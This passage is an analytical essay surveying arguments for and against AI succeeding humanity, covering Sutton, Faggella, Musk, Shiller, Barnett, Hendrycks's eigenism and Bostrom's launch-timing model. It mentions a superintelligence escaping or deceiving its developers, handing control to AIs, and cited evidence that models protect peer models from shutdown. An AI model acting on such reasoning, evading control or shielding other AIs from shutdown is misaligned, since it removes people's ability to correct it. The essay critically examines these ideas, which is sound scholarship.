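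Human-level intelligence isn't a natural stopping point either. Patel mentions that AlphaGo could beat any human at the board game Go and that a later program, AlphaZero, could beat AlphaGo every time. Only a decision to stop would keep researchers from going further, so this step of the argument depends on the claim that people can't coordinate.

The final step, from intelligence to power, is the most doubtful. Humans dominate chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are stronger, which supports the step. The link is looser among humans, where brilliant physicists generally work for politicians, but the gap between a person and a superintelligence might be more like the gap between species. Sutton also follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a far more intelligent system would by definition be better placed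 to get resources if that were one of its goals.

But the step leaves out whose goals the system is pursuing. A superintelligence that faithfully worked for people might control enormous resources on their behalf, as a trustee does. Succession in Sutton's sense follows only if nobody manages to build such a system, or if people choose to give up power. Alignment research tries to block the argument at this step by making such a system possible. Sutton has separate reasons for thinking that people shouldn't try to control AI.

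### From inevitable to good

Patel accepted all four steps and then asked what kind of succession it would be. Sutton granted that some outcomes would be worse than others but encouraged people to think positively. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust and stars to planets, then life, and now designed entities, and he thinks people should be proud of starting the last one. He says that whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or fear them as strangers "feels to me like a choice".

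If regarding AI as our offspring is a choice, people may choose differently from Sutton. And calling AI our offspring would do little to settle whether we should hand it power, as Patel pointed out. Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them.

Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. The point matters enough to him that Faggella subtitled *Richard Sutton*, a podcast episode with Sutton, "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". The argument has some merit, since a citizen who mourns the loss of human control may never have had any himself. But even a government that ignores its citizens' wishes has a reason to keep them alive, because it needs them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, whereas a society of capable machines wouldn't need them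 for anything.

He also argued that people who think the world is in good shape will be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel replied that before the Russian Revolution, the tsar's misrule was a real reason to want change, but a sensible Russian would have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind before supporting them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against a feeling of entitlement. He advised people to concentrate on their own lives and families, because those who insist on a particular future for the whole world end up in conflict.

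That advice is hard to reconcile with building superintelligence. A company that creates humanity's successor goes well beyond its local goals and imposes one future on everyone who would have preferred another.

### The comparison with children

Patel then suggested thinking about AI the way parents think about their children. He said it would be overbearing to decide that a son must become president, but that most parents try to raise children who are honest and refuse to take part in something harmful, so that they behave decently if they ever hold power. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents manage to give their children a good education anyway.

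Sutton largely came to agree. He accepted that teaching general principles might make good outcomes more likely, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He said the children will still come up with values that seem strange to their grandparents. The two men's positions were now close, since a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do is instil sound principles in an AI before it becomes powerful.

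The usual objection to comparing AI successors to children is that parents consent to having children and then live alongside them for decades. Hardly anyone has consented to a machine successor, and the machines might push people aside in the middle of their lives, which would be objectionable even if their own children did it.

The best successionist reply is that nobody consents to the next generation as a whole. Even people without children grow old in a world run by other people's children, who outvote them and drop customs they loved. Most of us accept this because the old keep their rights and live out their lives. Succession by AI could work the same way. Over a century or two, machines would take on more of the world's work while everybody enjoyed Moravec's comfortable retirement. Nobody would die early, and people would have fewer children, or none, because they preferred it.

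This is a good reply, and it is hard to say whom such a succession would wrong. Someone could still object that the permanent absence of humans is bad in itself, even if it has no victim. But the reply gives little support to rapid development. A voluntary change takes as long as people need to be persuaded, and some never will be. Retired humans would also have to trust the machines to keep paying their pensions after the machines could safely stop. Human parents can rely on affection, the law and their children's own expectation of growing old. Engineers would have to build something into AI that serves the same purpose, and get it right before the machines took over.

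### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast on which Sutton appeared, has done more than anyone else to describe what a good successor would be like. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He thinks the aim of advanced AI should be to create one.

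Faggella argues that an AI successor must be conscious, because otherwise nobody would be there to experience anything worthwhile. It must also have autopoiesis, literally self-creation, by which he means that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the sum of such powers "potentia", a word he takes from Spinoza for everything that lets a living thing persist. Shapiro, who once held similar views but no longer does, describes the idea as a moral duty to produce a superior species and step aside in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

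These standards rule out the paperclip maker and even an impressive civilisation of machines with no inner life. They also rule out a conscious machine that settled into endless identical bliss, because it would lack autopoiesis. For people who hold these standards, the ordinary P(doom) measures the wrong thing, since it counts the end of humanity as doom even if something better follows. In *AI After Us*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella about successions to avoid and Faggella's "cosmic p(doom)".

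Neither trait requires the successor to treat people well, since a conscious and endlessly inventive mind could still kill everyone. Faggella's definition does let people decide, and they might refuse to "gladly prefer" a killer. But kindness to humans then becomes a third requirement, and he needs to say how much weight it has.

Choosing a successor is also an alignment problem. A developer would have to give a system the right traits, verify that it had them, and make sure they survived once the system began to rewrite itself. Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, so a developer could not yet verify that trait. Anyone who builds superintelligence without solving these problems leaves the successor's traits to chance. AIs would still face the same difficulty after humans were gone. Sutton told Patel that an AI that sent out copies of itself to learn, and then absorbed what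 they had learned, might take in viruses or "hidden goals" that could destroy it.

This puts Faggella at odds with a common picture of successionism. In a passage from a Vox article that Torres quotes, Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who think it wrong even to align AIs with human values. Faggella wants AI to have values that outgrow human ones, but he has specific views about what those values should be. He wants AI to succeed humanity, but not as fast as possible, and he considers the present race between companies reckless.

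In 2025 Faggella brought about a hundred researchers, philosophers and technologists to a San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". He held another in New York the same year. Kylie Robison reported in Wired that he organised the San Francisco event because people at the big labs know AI could end humanity but have incentives not to say so.

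The other speakers also worried about alignment. Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher, warned that building AI without understanding consciousness could lead people to enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't. The essayist Ginevra Davis doubted that human values could be translated into machines at all and proposed "cosmic alignment", in which AI seeks universal values that people haven't yet discovered. It is hard to see how anyone would recognise such a value. If the AI reported that suffering was good, its makers would use their own human values to conclude that it had gone wrong.

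### Thiel's hesitation

Some powerful people sound like successionists without clearly being so. In a June 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time, said there were many questions implicit in that one, and answered yes only when Douthat asked more directly.

A clip of a billionaire hesitating to say that humanity should survive was bound to spread, but Thiel's explanation is reasonable. He wants people to change so radically that he can't easily say whether the human race should endure until he knows whether the changed people count as human. His hesitation is therefore little evidence of whether he would accept replacement by separate AI minds.

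### Musk the bootloader

Musk's remarks are harder to reconcile, partly because he has made so many. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Davis in Arena Magazine, traces the bootloader metaphor to August 2014, when Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that it was "increasingly probable" that they were. He repeated the thought in April 2025 without saying that he hoped otherwise. Davis read the later post as that of a man who had given up, though with some awe at the process he was describing. In the October 2026 post, Musk went further and spoke of success.

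The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this terrifying and said that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, presenting the post as a new version of an old warning from a man who still worries about AI safety.

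The metaphor doesn't show which of these readings is right. Marcus argued that "bootloaders exist to be replaced" (in Torres, 2026, *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*). But as Davis notes, a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. The bootloader stops running, and the computer needs it again at the next restart.

Musk's record is also mixed. Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's AI company xAI, wrote that people should build a "worthy successor" and accept their fate if it took them apart for their atoms. According to Torres, Musk fired Druggan soon after learning of the post. Torres thinks Musk has since come to share Druggan's view.

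His longer statements make that unlikely. In the Tablet interview, Musk considered whether it would be a tragedy if humans were only a bootloader. He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but said that this is no reason for humans to make way for it. Huxiu reports that he most likes the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*, he has also predicted that an AI that thought far enough ahead would want to raise the birth rate and take humanity to the stars.

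He told Tablet that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, so people should remain as a safeguard. In a 2024 talk covered by Nordot, he similarly described biological intelligence as "a backstop". This fits the comparison of humans to a bootloader, which a computer needs after a crash. His reason for keeping humans around is less reassuring than his conclusion, because it would no longer apply if the machines proved robust enough to manage without a backup.

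In October 2026 Musk told Isaacson that humans can't keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026) reports that he compared their position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance. He hopes a sufficiently curious superintelligence would find human civilisation worth preserving, though people have destroyed much of chimpanzees' habitat despite being curious about them.

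So Musk's stated position is closer to what Williams calls handoverism, the belief that humanity should give control of its future to an all-powerful AI (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). But Musk presents the loss of control as a fact, not a duty. Some safety-focused critics also hold a version of this view. Torres describes "AI 2040", a plan co-written by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, as ending with people willingly handing power to AIs they have come to trust. Amodei rejected handoverism on behalf of himself and Anthropic in late November 2026, but Williams finds this hard to believe given Amodei's earlier writing and his colleagues' statements.

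People survive a handover of control to AI if it goes well. A handover requires better alignment than almost any other plan, because once people have given up control, they can't correct an AI that turns out to be a bad ruler.

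## The argument from total welfare

Faggella wants a successor with particular traits. Total utilitarians could welcome one for a simpler reason, namely that it might be happier than we are. Total utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever enjoys it. It can lead to replacement in five steps:

1. Only wellbeing matters in itself, and it matters equally in any mind.
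2. AI minds can be conscious and can enjoy wellbeing.
3. The same land and energy could support far more AIs than people, and the AIs could be far happier.
4. Resources are finite, so people use up some that would produce more wellbeing if AIs had them.
5. A future in which AIs take humanity's place could therefore contain more wellbeing, which would make it better.

Torres explains that this theory treats people as "containers" of value. If something else could hold more value using fewer resources, the theory gives no reason to prefer people.

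### Shiller's case for stepping aside

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller reached this conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* without assuming total utilitarianism. He relied on the much milder-sounding principle that if we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations while sacrificing comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.

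Shiller defends it with the example of global warming. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. But large policies also affect who has children and when, so the people who suffered from the heat would not have existed under a different policy. If heating the planet is still wrong, it must be because we chose a worse-off population over a better-off one, since the policy didn't make the people who suffered worse off. He argues that the same complaint then applies to anyone who could create a much happier population and doesn't.

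He also assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy, and that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and ageing. If so, the resources that now sustain people would do more good sustaining artificial creatures, so "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

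Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humans with artificial beings, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He imagines people choosing to have artificial offspring, or each generation being much smaller than the one before, with artificial offspring keeping the last humans company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

He also responds to the suggestion that we improve humans instead, arguing that evolution didn't design our bodies to be easy to repair and that even perfected people would need food and space. Some people value humanity for the diversity it adds, but he replies that designed minds could vary much more than people do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

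Shiller accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could reasonably reject the step from global warming to replacement. Perhaps we owe future people good lives, but not the best lives possible. Heating the planet would violate that duty, but having ordinary children would not. The condition that replacement require little sacrifice is also hard to meet, since many people would consider human extinction an enormous loss even if they lived comfortably throughout.

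The argument doesn't support hurrying either, because Shiller assumes that engineers can give AIs whatever character they choose, and engineers who can do that have already solved much of the alignment problem.

### Barnett on AIs that nobody aligned

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, drops that assumption in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He asks what a total utilitarian should think of AIs that don't share human preferences and might kill us.

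Utilitarians have often said that the deaths are not the main reason extinction would be bad. Torres quotes the philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors, who wrote that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". They thought the absence of future generations would be the worst thing. An asteroid could cause that, but Barnett argues that a utilitarian can't treat extinction caused by AIs the same way, because the AIs would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own.

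The argument then depends on whether the AIs' civilisation would have any value. Barnett points out that fulfilling a goal can feel good even if the goal isn't admirable. A person can get real satisfaction from a luxury wristwatch, and an AI might get it from a paperclip. Consciousness may not be rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. AIs also learn largely from human data, so their preferences may resemble ours even if alignment fails.

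Nor do humans try very hard to maximise total wellbeing. Few are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment depends on what one cares about:

| What matters most | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing of all minds over the long run | Unclear, perhaps about zero | Unclear |
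| Survival of the human species | Clearly positive | Positive if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly positive | Probably negative unless the risk is very high |

He finds the first and third views the most convincing, so he supports alignment research but not a pause. He rejects the second as speciesist. He says someone who cared above all about the species might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even if billions of people died early as a result. He asks why anyone would value an abstract category over the individuals in it.

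Barnett is right that an AI civilisation might have moral worth. His estimate that alignment is roughly neutral is weaker, because he treats wellbeing mostly as a by-product of beings getting what they want. Someone who set out to create wellbeing might produce far more of it from the same resources. If a civilisation devoted 1% of its resources to this and produced wellbeing 1,000 times as efficiently, that 1% would yield about ten times as much as everything else combined. A total utilitarian should therefore care a great deal whether anyone in charge of the future aims to create wellbeing. Some humans have that aim, but nobody knows whether unaligned AIs would.

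### What a small chance of consciousness can justify

The argument can seem to work even for someone who doubts that AIs will ever be conscious. Let H be the value of a human future, A the value of an AI future if its minds are conscious, and q the probability that they are. If they aren't conscious, the AI future is worth nothing. Its expected value is then:

q × A + (1 − q) × 0 = qA

Replacement has higher expected welfare than the human future when qA is greater than H. If A is 1,000 times H, any q above 0.1% is enough. At a q of 0.2%, replacement has twice the expected welfare of the human future, despite a 99.8% chance that it would leave nobody to experience anything.

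This calculation assumes that conscious AIs would be happy. Suppose instead that they would be happy with probability p and would otherwise suffer just as intensely, making their future worth −A. The expected value of replacement is then qA(2p − 1). If p is 60%, replacement is the better option only if q exceeds 0.5%. If p is 50%, the expected value is zero, so replacement is the worse option however large A is.

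The ratio of A to H can also be manipulated. Torres cites an estimate by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth, about 500 trillion people would live in that time. Dividing the first number by the second gives an A about 2 × 10⁴³ times H, so almost any chance that the AIs are conscious would be enough. But this compares AIs that settle the universe with humans who stay on Earth. If people, or digital minds that they create, can settle it too, most of the difference disappears.

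Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above the certainty of something good. Many regard this as a sign that the theory is flawed, particularly when everyone's future is at stake and the probability is a guess. The conclusion here depends on whether q is 0.1% or 0.01%, and no existing test for consciousness can distinguish the two.

Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it looks, though. Suppose you would accept a 1% reduction in your chance of a good outcome if the outcome became 1,000 times better, which seems reasonable. If you accept the same offer 688 times in a row, your chance falls below 0.1%. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse, and say that no improvement in the outcome could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. That is a strange belief, but many people would find it easier to accept than gambling humanity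 on a 0.2% chance.

### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery gives a simpler reason to reject replacement in *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to defend. She opposes replacement because of "a preference toward my own kind". She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels similarly about the human species.

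She accepts gradual change if each generation endorses the next, as when our ancestors evolved into us. She rejects a change more like one in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that a preference isn't good just because evolution produced it. But wanting to hurt an opponent is wrong because it harms the opponent, while wanting one's family to continue doesn't by itself hurt anybody.

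In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tests the charge of speciesism by imagining an alien invasion. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, and they plan to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. Alexander expects that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

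Replacement as Shiller describes it involves no killing, so the example doesn't refute Shiller's argument. But it does require people to agree, and they won't if most of them share Panickssery's preference.

Panickssery thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low. If it weren't, she would worry that a large part of the alignment community seems willing to let a sufficiently aligned AI replace humanity. Alignment protects people only if the values that developers give the AI include keeping people around.

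### Hendrycks's warning about AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, shares that worry and considers it urgent. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, he argues that a large fraction of the people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way, and that their influence endangers humanity. He thinks utilitarians are more dangerous than accelerationists because they are more common among the industry's leaders and sound kinder.

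His only numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and that about another 5% would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and someone can expect AI to be morally better than us without being a utilitarian.

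The rest of the evidence is mostly about personal connections. Many people who work on alignment have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main organisations, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement. These connections show that effective altruists have influence at Anthropic, but a marriage or a shared house is very weak evidence of anyone's view of human extinction.

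Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but he fears what they would do if forced to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in control of AI, he suggests, utilitarians might see the decision as a terrible loss of future wellbeing and release an AI that could take over. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

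He also criticises a compromise described by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which AIs that are very good at turning resources into wellbeing would get 99.99% of everything and humans would get 0.01%. He says people would be living "in a terrarium", but 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars is at least 10 million. If wellbeing is proportional to resources, the compromise also gives up almost none of the possible wellbeing, so a total utilitarian has little reason to insist on human extinction. Hendrycks answers that utilitarians might not get to choose the compromise, because they don't fully control how AI develops. He is right, but that is a reason to want more control over AI, which most alignment researchers want too.

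Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of its own development, the US government might block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. He doesn't explain how officials would identify them, and blocking their influence might not solve the problem anyway. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They find that all three endorse general principles that could give human interests very low priority, though the books' own proposals are fairly conservative.

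### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative to utilitarianism is a theory that builds in partiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent u should judge an outcome by this sum:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) measures i's connection to u, meaning how much of u's distinctive information i also carries. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants high values for a spouse or child and low but positive values for strangers.

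In his preferred version, individuals who carry the same piece of information split the credit for it, which is how eigenism avoids favoring the replacement of humans by AIs. If there were a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and 100 trillion AIs with 0.01 each, the AIs' total would be ten times larger, so a total utilitarian would prefer them. A human community that follows eigenism would give the AIs very little weight, because the AIs share almost none of its history and split the credit for any generic traits they share with it.

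Hendrycks also derives a new approach to alignment from the theory. If an AI had years of private history with a particular person, that person would carry part of the AI's identity, and the AI would protect her as part of itself. He therefore sees personalisation and privacy as safety features, and distrusts a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike.

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, had already attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He objects that it would give him more reason to help a stranger who shared his favourite colour. Because the theory divides moral weight among copies, it also implies that making a million copies of a man being tortured makes things almost no worse. By Adelstein's reading of Hendrycks's rough estimates, each of us should give ourselves about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger.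 Hendrycks calls those estimates illustrative, but even a much smaller ratio would be hard to square with the common-sense morality he hopes to capture.

Eigenism also protects people only from agents connected to them. An AI that followed it would care most about systems like itself, and Hendrycks cites evidence that models act to protect their peers from being shut down. Human safety would depend on whether the bonds he wants to engineer were stronger than the AI's ties to other AIs.

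Effective altruists discussed the September essay on their online forum in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The person who posted it called it excellent and well informed, but one commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. The commenter pointed out that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked. Another asked whether a theory that favours people like oneself would justify sexism, racism and nationalism.

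These are serious objections to partiality as a general principle. But slave owners used partiality to justify mistreating people who already existed. Someone who would rather have human descendants than build a population of AIs mistreats nobody, because AIs that never exist have no interests to violate. The parallel with slavery becomes much closer once conscious AIs exist. Panickssery's preference would be a poor justification for tormenting them or for deleting them for convenience.

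### Why many utilitarians favour caution

On most views of rights, it is wrong to kill people merely because others would be happier with the resources, however many others there are. Total utilitarianism has no such rule at its foundation, which is a common reason for rejecting it. Barnett himself says that extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, but he doesn't think it would be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

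The possibility that A is far larger than H made replacement look attractive, but it also gives a utilitarian who ignores rights a reason to be careful. If A is 1,000 times H, each percentage point that research adds to q is worth ten human futures. Making sure that AI minds are conscious and happy would be among the most valuable things anyone could do, and it would be reckless to give up control of the future before finding out whether they are. One commenter in the forum discussion, who would like to see a flourishing sentient superintelligence, objected that a misaligned one would pursue "arbitrary inscrutable goals" rather than anybody's wellbeing.

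Extinction is also irreversible, whereas people who keep control can hand it over later. Suppose q is 0.2% and humanity can wait until it knows whether AIs are conscious, then choose A if they are and keep H if they aren't. The expected value of waiting is 0.002 × 1,000H + 0.998 × H, or about 3H, compared with 2H for replacing humanity now and H for never replacing it. Waiting also leaves time to discover that total utilitarianism is false.

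A commenter on Barnett's essay made this case for keeping options open, as a reason for total utilitarians to support alignment and perhaps a slowdown. Barnett replied that the argument gives human values a special place, since keeping the option is valuable only if people would later use it well. He added that waiting isn't neutral, because everyone alive now would die of old age and be replaced by a new generation of humans. This reduces the value of waiting, but a utilitarian who hurries for that reason has to trust that the AIs would choose better than people, and by Barnett's own account the evidence is mixed.

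The argument seems to have changed what some utilitarians work on more than it has made them want extinction. One reader thanked Barnett and said they had moved from AI safety to animal welfare partly because they doubted whether misaligned AI would be bad.

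## The argument that delay costs human lives

Barnett opposes a pause because people alive today would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Advocates who want humans to survive and flourish often argue this way, and the argument doesn't require unusual views about physics or the moral worth of machines.

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen made the popular version of the case in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). The first, published on the website of his investment firm a16z, describes AI as a computer program "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He says that AI has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune by Shin, 2023).

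The manifesto adds an argument about stagnation:

1. Societies "grow or die", as Andreessen puts it. When growth stops, people fight over what there is, and eventually the society collapses.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries have shrinking populations and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going.
3. AI is an especially powerful technology. Medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together, according to a passage in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).
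4. Slowing AI therefore costs the lives that it would have saved. 404 Media quotes his conclusion that letting such deaths happen is "a form of murder".

The first two steps contain a lot of truth. Economic growth has paid for clean water, vaccines and hospitals, and a country that gave up on new technology would probably regret it. But an economy can keep growing while one technology is held back for safety checks, as new drugs and aircraft are. The stagnation argument is a good argument against banning AI forever, but a much weaker one against delaying the most powerful systems by a few years. 404 Media complained that Andreessen was arguing against a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in general.

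Andreessen's charge of murder leaves out the deaths that caution can prevent. When a drug regulator demands another year of trials, some patients die waiting, and those deaths matter. But hardly anyone calls the regulator a murderer, because trials also stop bad drugs from killing people. Andreessen can ignore the deaths that caution prevents only because he assumes that AI won't kill anyone. If he is wrong, rushing AI development would also be a form of murder by his own standard.

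Andreessen doesn't seem to have changed his mind. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from 2023, and a few days later it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. Reissued interviews are weak evidence of his current views, but his political spending also suggests they haven't changed.

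### Bostrom's version, with the danger included

Nick Bostrom takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but still finds a case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

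The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. It gives no weight to future generations or to the happy AIs that a total utilitarian might want to create.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which would give an average lifespan of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x standing for P(doom), launching gives people more expected years of life when:

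(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

Assuming a lifespan of 1,000 years instead of 1,400 barely changes the threshold, which becomes 96%. But the threshold depends heavily on whether superintelligence defeats ageing at all, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years to the average life.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same calculation would favour killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% their 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting technology progress even if the averages are the same. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody should quote the 97% as a level of risk worth taking. The commenter's scenario, though horrible, is better than Bostrom's gamble in one respect,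 because it leaves some people alive to continue the species.

### What a year's delay costs

Comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it is also a mistake, because humanity can launch it later, when alignment researchers have made it safer, just as a heart patient can wait for a better surgeon. Policy should depend on whether another year of waiting prevents more deaths than it causes.

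At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose P(doom) is 10% today. A launch now gives each person a 90% chance of reaching the good future. If everyone waits a year, 99.25% of them will still be alive, so waiting gives the average person a better chance if the new P(doom), p, satisfies:

0.9925 × (1 − p) > 0.90, so p < 9.3%

A year's delay is therefore worth it if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The required cut is smaller when the danger is greater, because less is lost by postponing a launch that will probably fail. It is less than 0.4 points at a P(doom) of 50% and about 0.75 points at 1%, where a year of work would have to remove three quarters of the risk. Someone with a very low P(doom) can reasonably want to hurry for this reason alone.

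The calculation assumes that a successful launch helps everyone equally and immediately, that a failed one kills everybody, and that no other catastrophe happens in the meantime. It leaves out the value of the extra year of ordinary life, which slightly favours waiting. It also assumes that researchers would use the year to make AI safer, which many advocates doubt.

Bostrom works out the best delay under similar assumptions. If safety work shrinks the risk by the same percentage every year, the delay that gives people the most expected years of life is:

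t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

P₀ is P(doom) today, and r is the rate at which it shrinks (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Some of his results are:

| Fall in risk per year | P(doom) of 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
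| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research achieves a lot quickly. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and the research makes slow but real progress.

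These results depend heavily on one simplification. To give the average person 40 more years, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most people die old. At a P(doom) of 10%, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but only 0.7 points at the actual rate. A year of research that lowered P(doom) from 10% to 9% would therefore justify waiting at the actual rate but not at his.

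The same correction turns the 8 months in the table into about 11 years. The true figure would be slightly lower, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The correction has less effect if people value distant benefits less. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes life after success is twice as good, he finds that an immediate launch is best in this case. With the real death rate, it is best to wait about two and a half years.

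### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and get its help. He expects progress to slow again after a few months, once they have solved the easier problems. Waiting just after the system is built should therefore improve safety more than waiting for the same length of time beforehand.

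Bostrom sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build such a system quickly and then pause before releasing it. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause before release is a little under four months if P(doom) is 20% today, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

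This argument supports racing to build superintelligence, but not releasing it as soon as it works. It also relies on developers being able to contain a finished system while they study it, though a dangerous enough system might escape or deceive them before anybody decided to launch it. The leading company would also have to pause while its rivals caught up. Bostrom says any company's current lead is only a few months, so the pause might end before the research was done.

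He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might impose one too early and find that nobody will accept another when it matters. They might exempt the military, which would push AI towards weapons. Research might move to less careful countries. A short pause might become permanent. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

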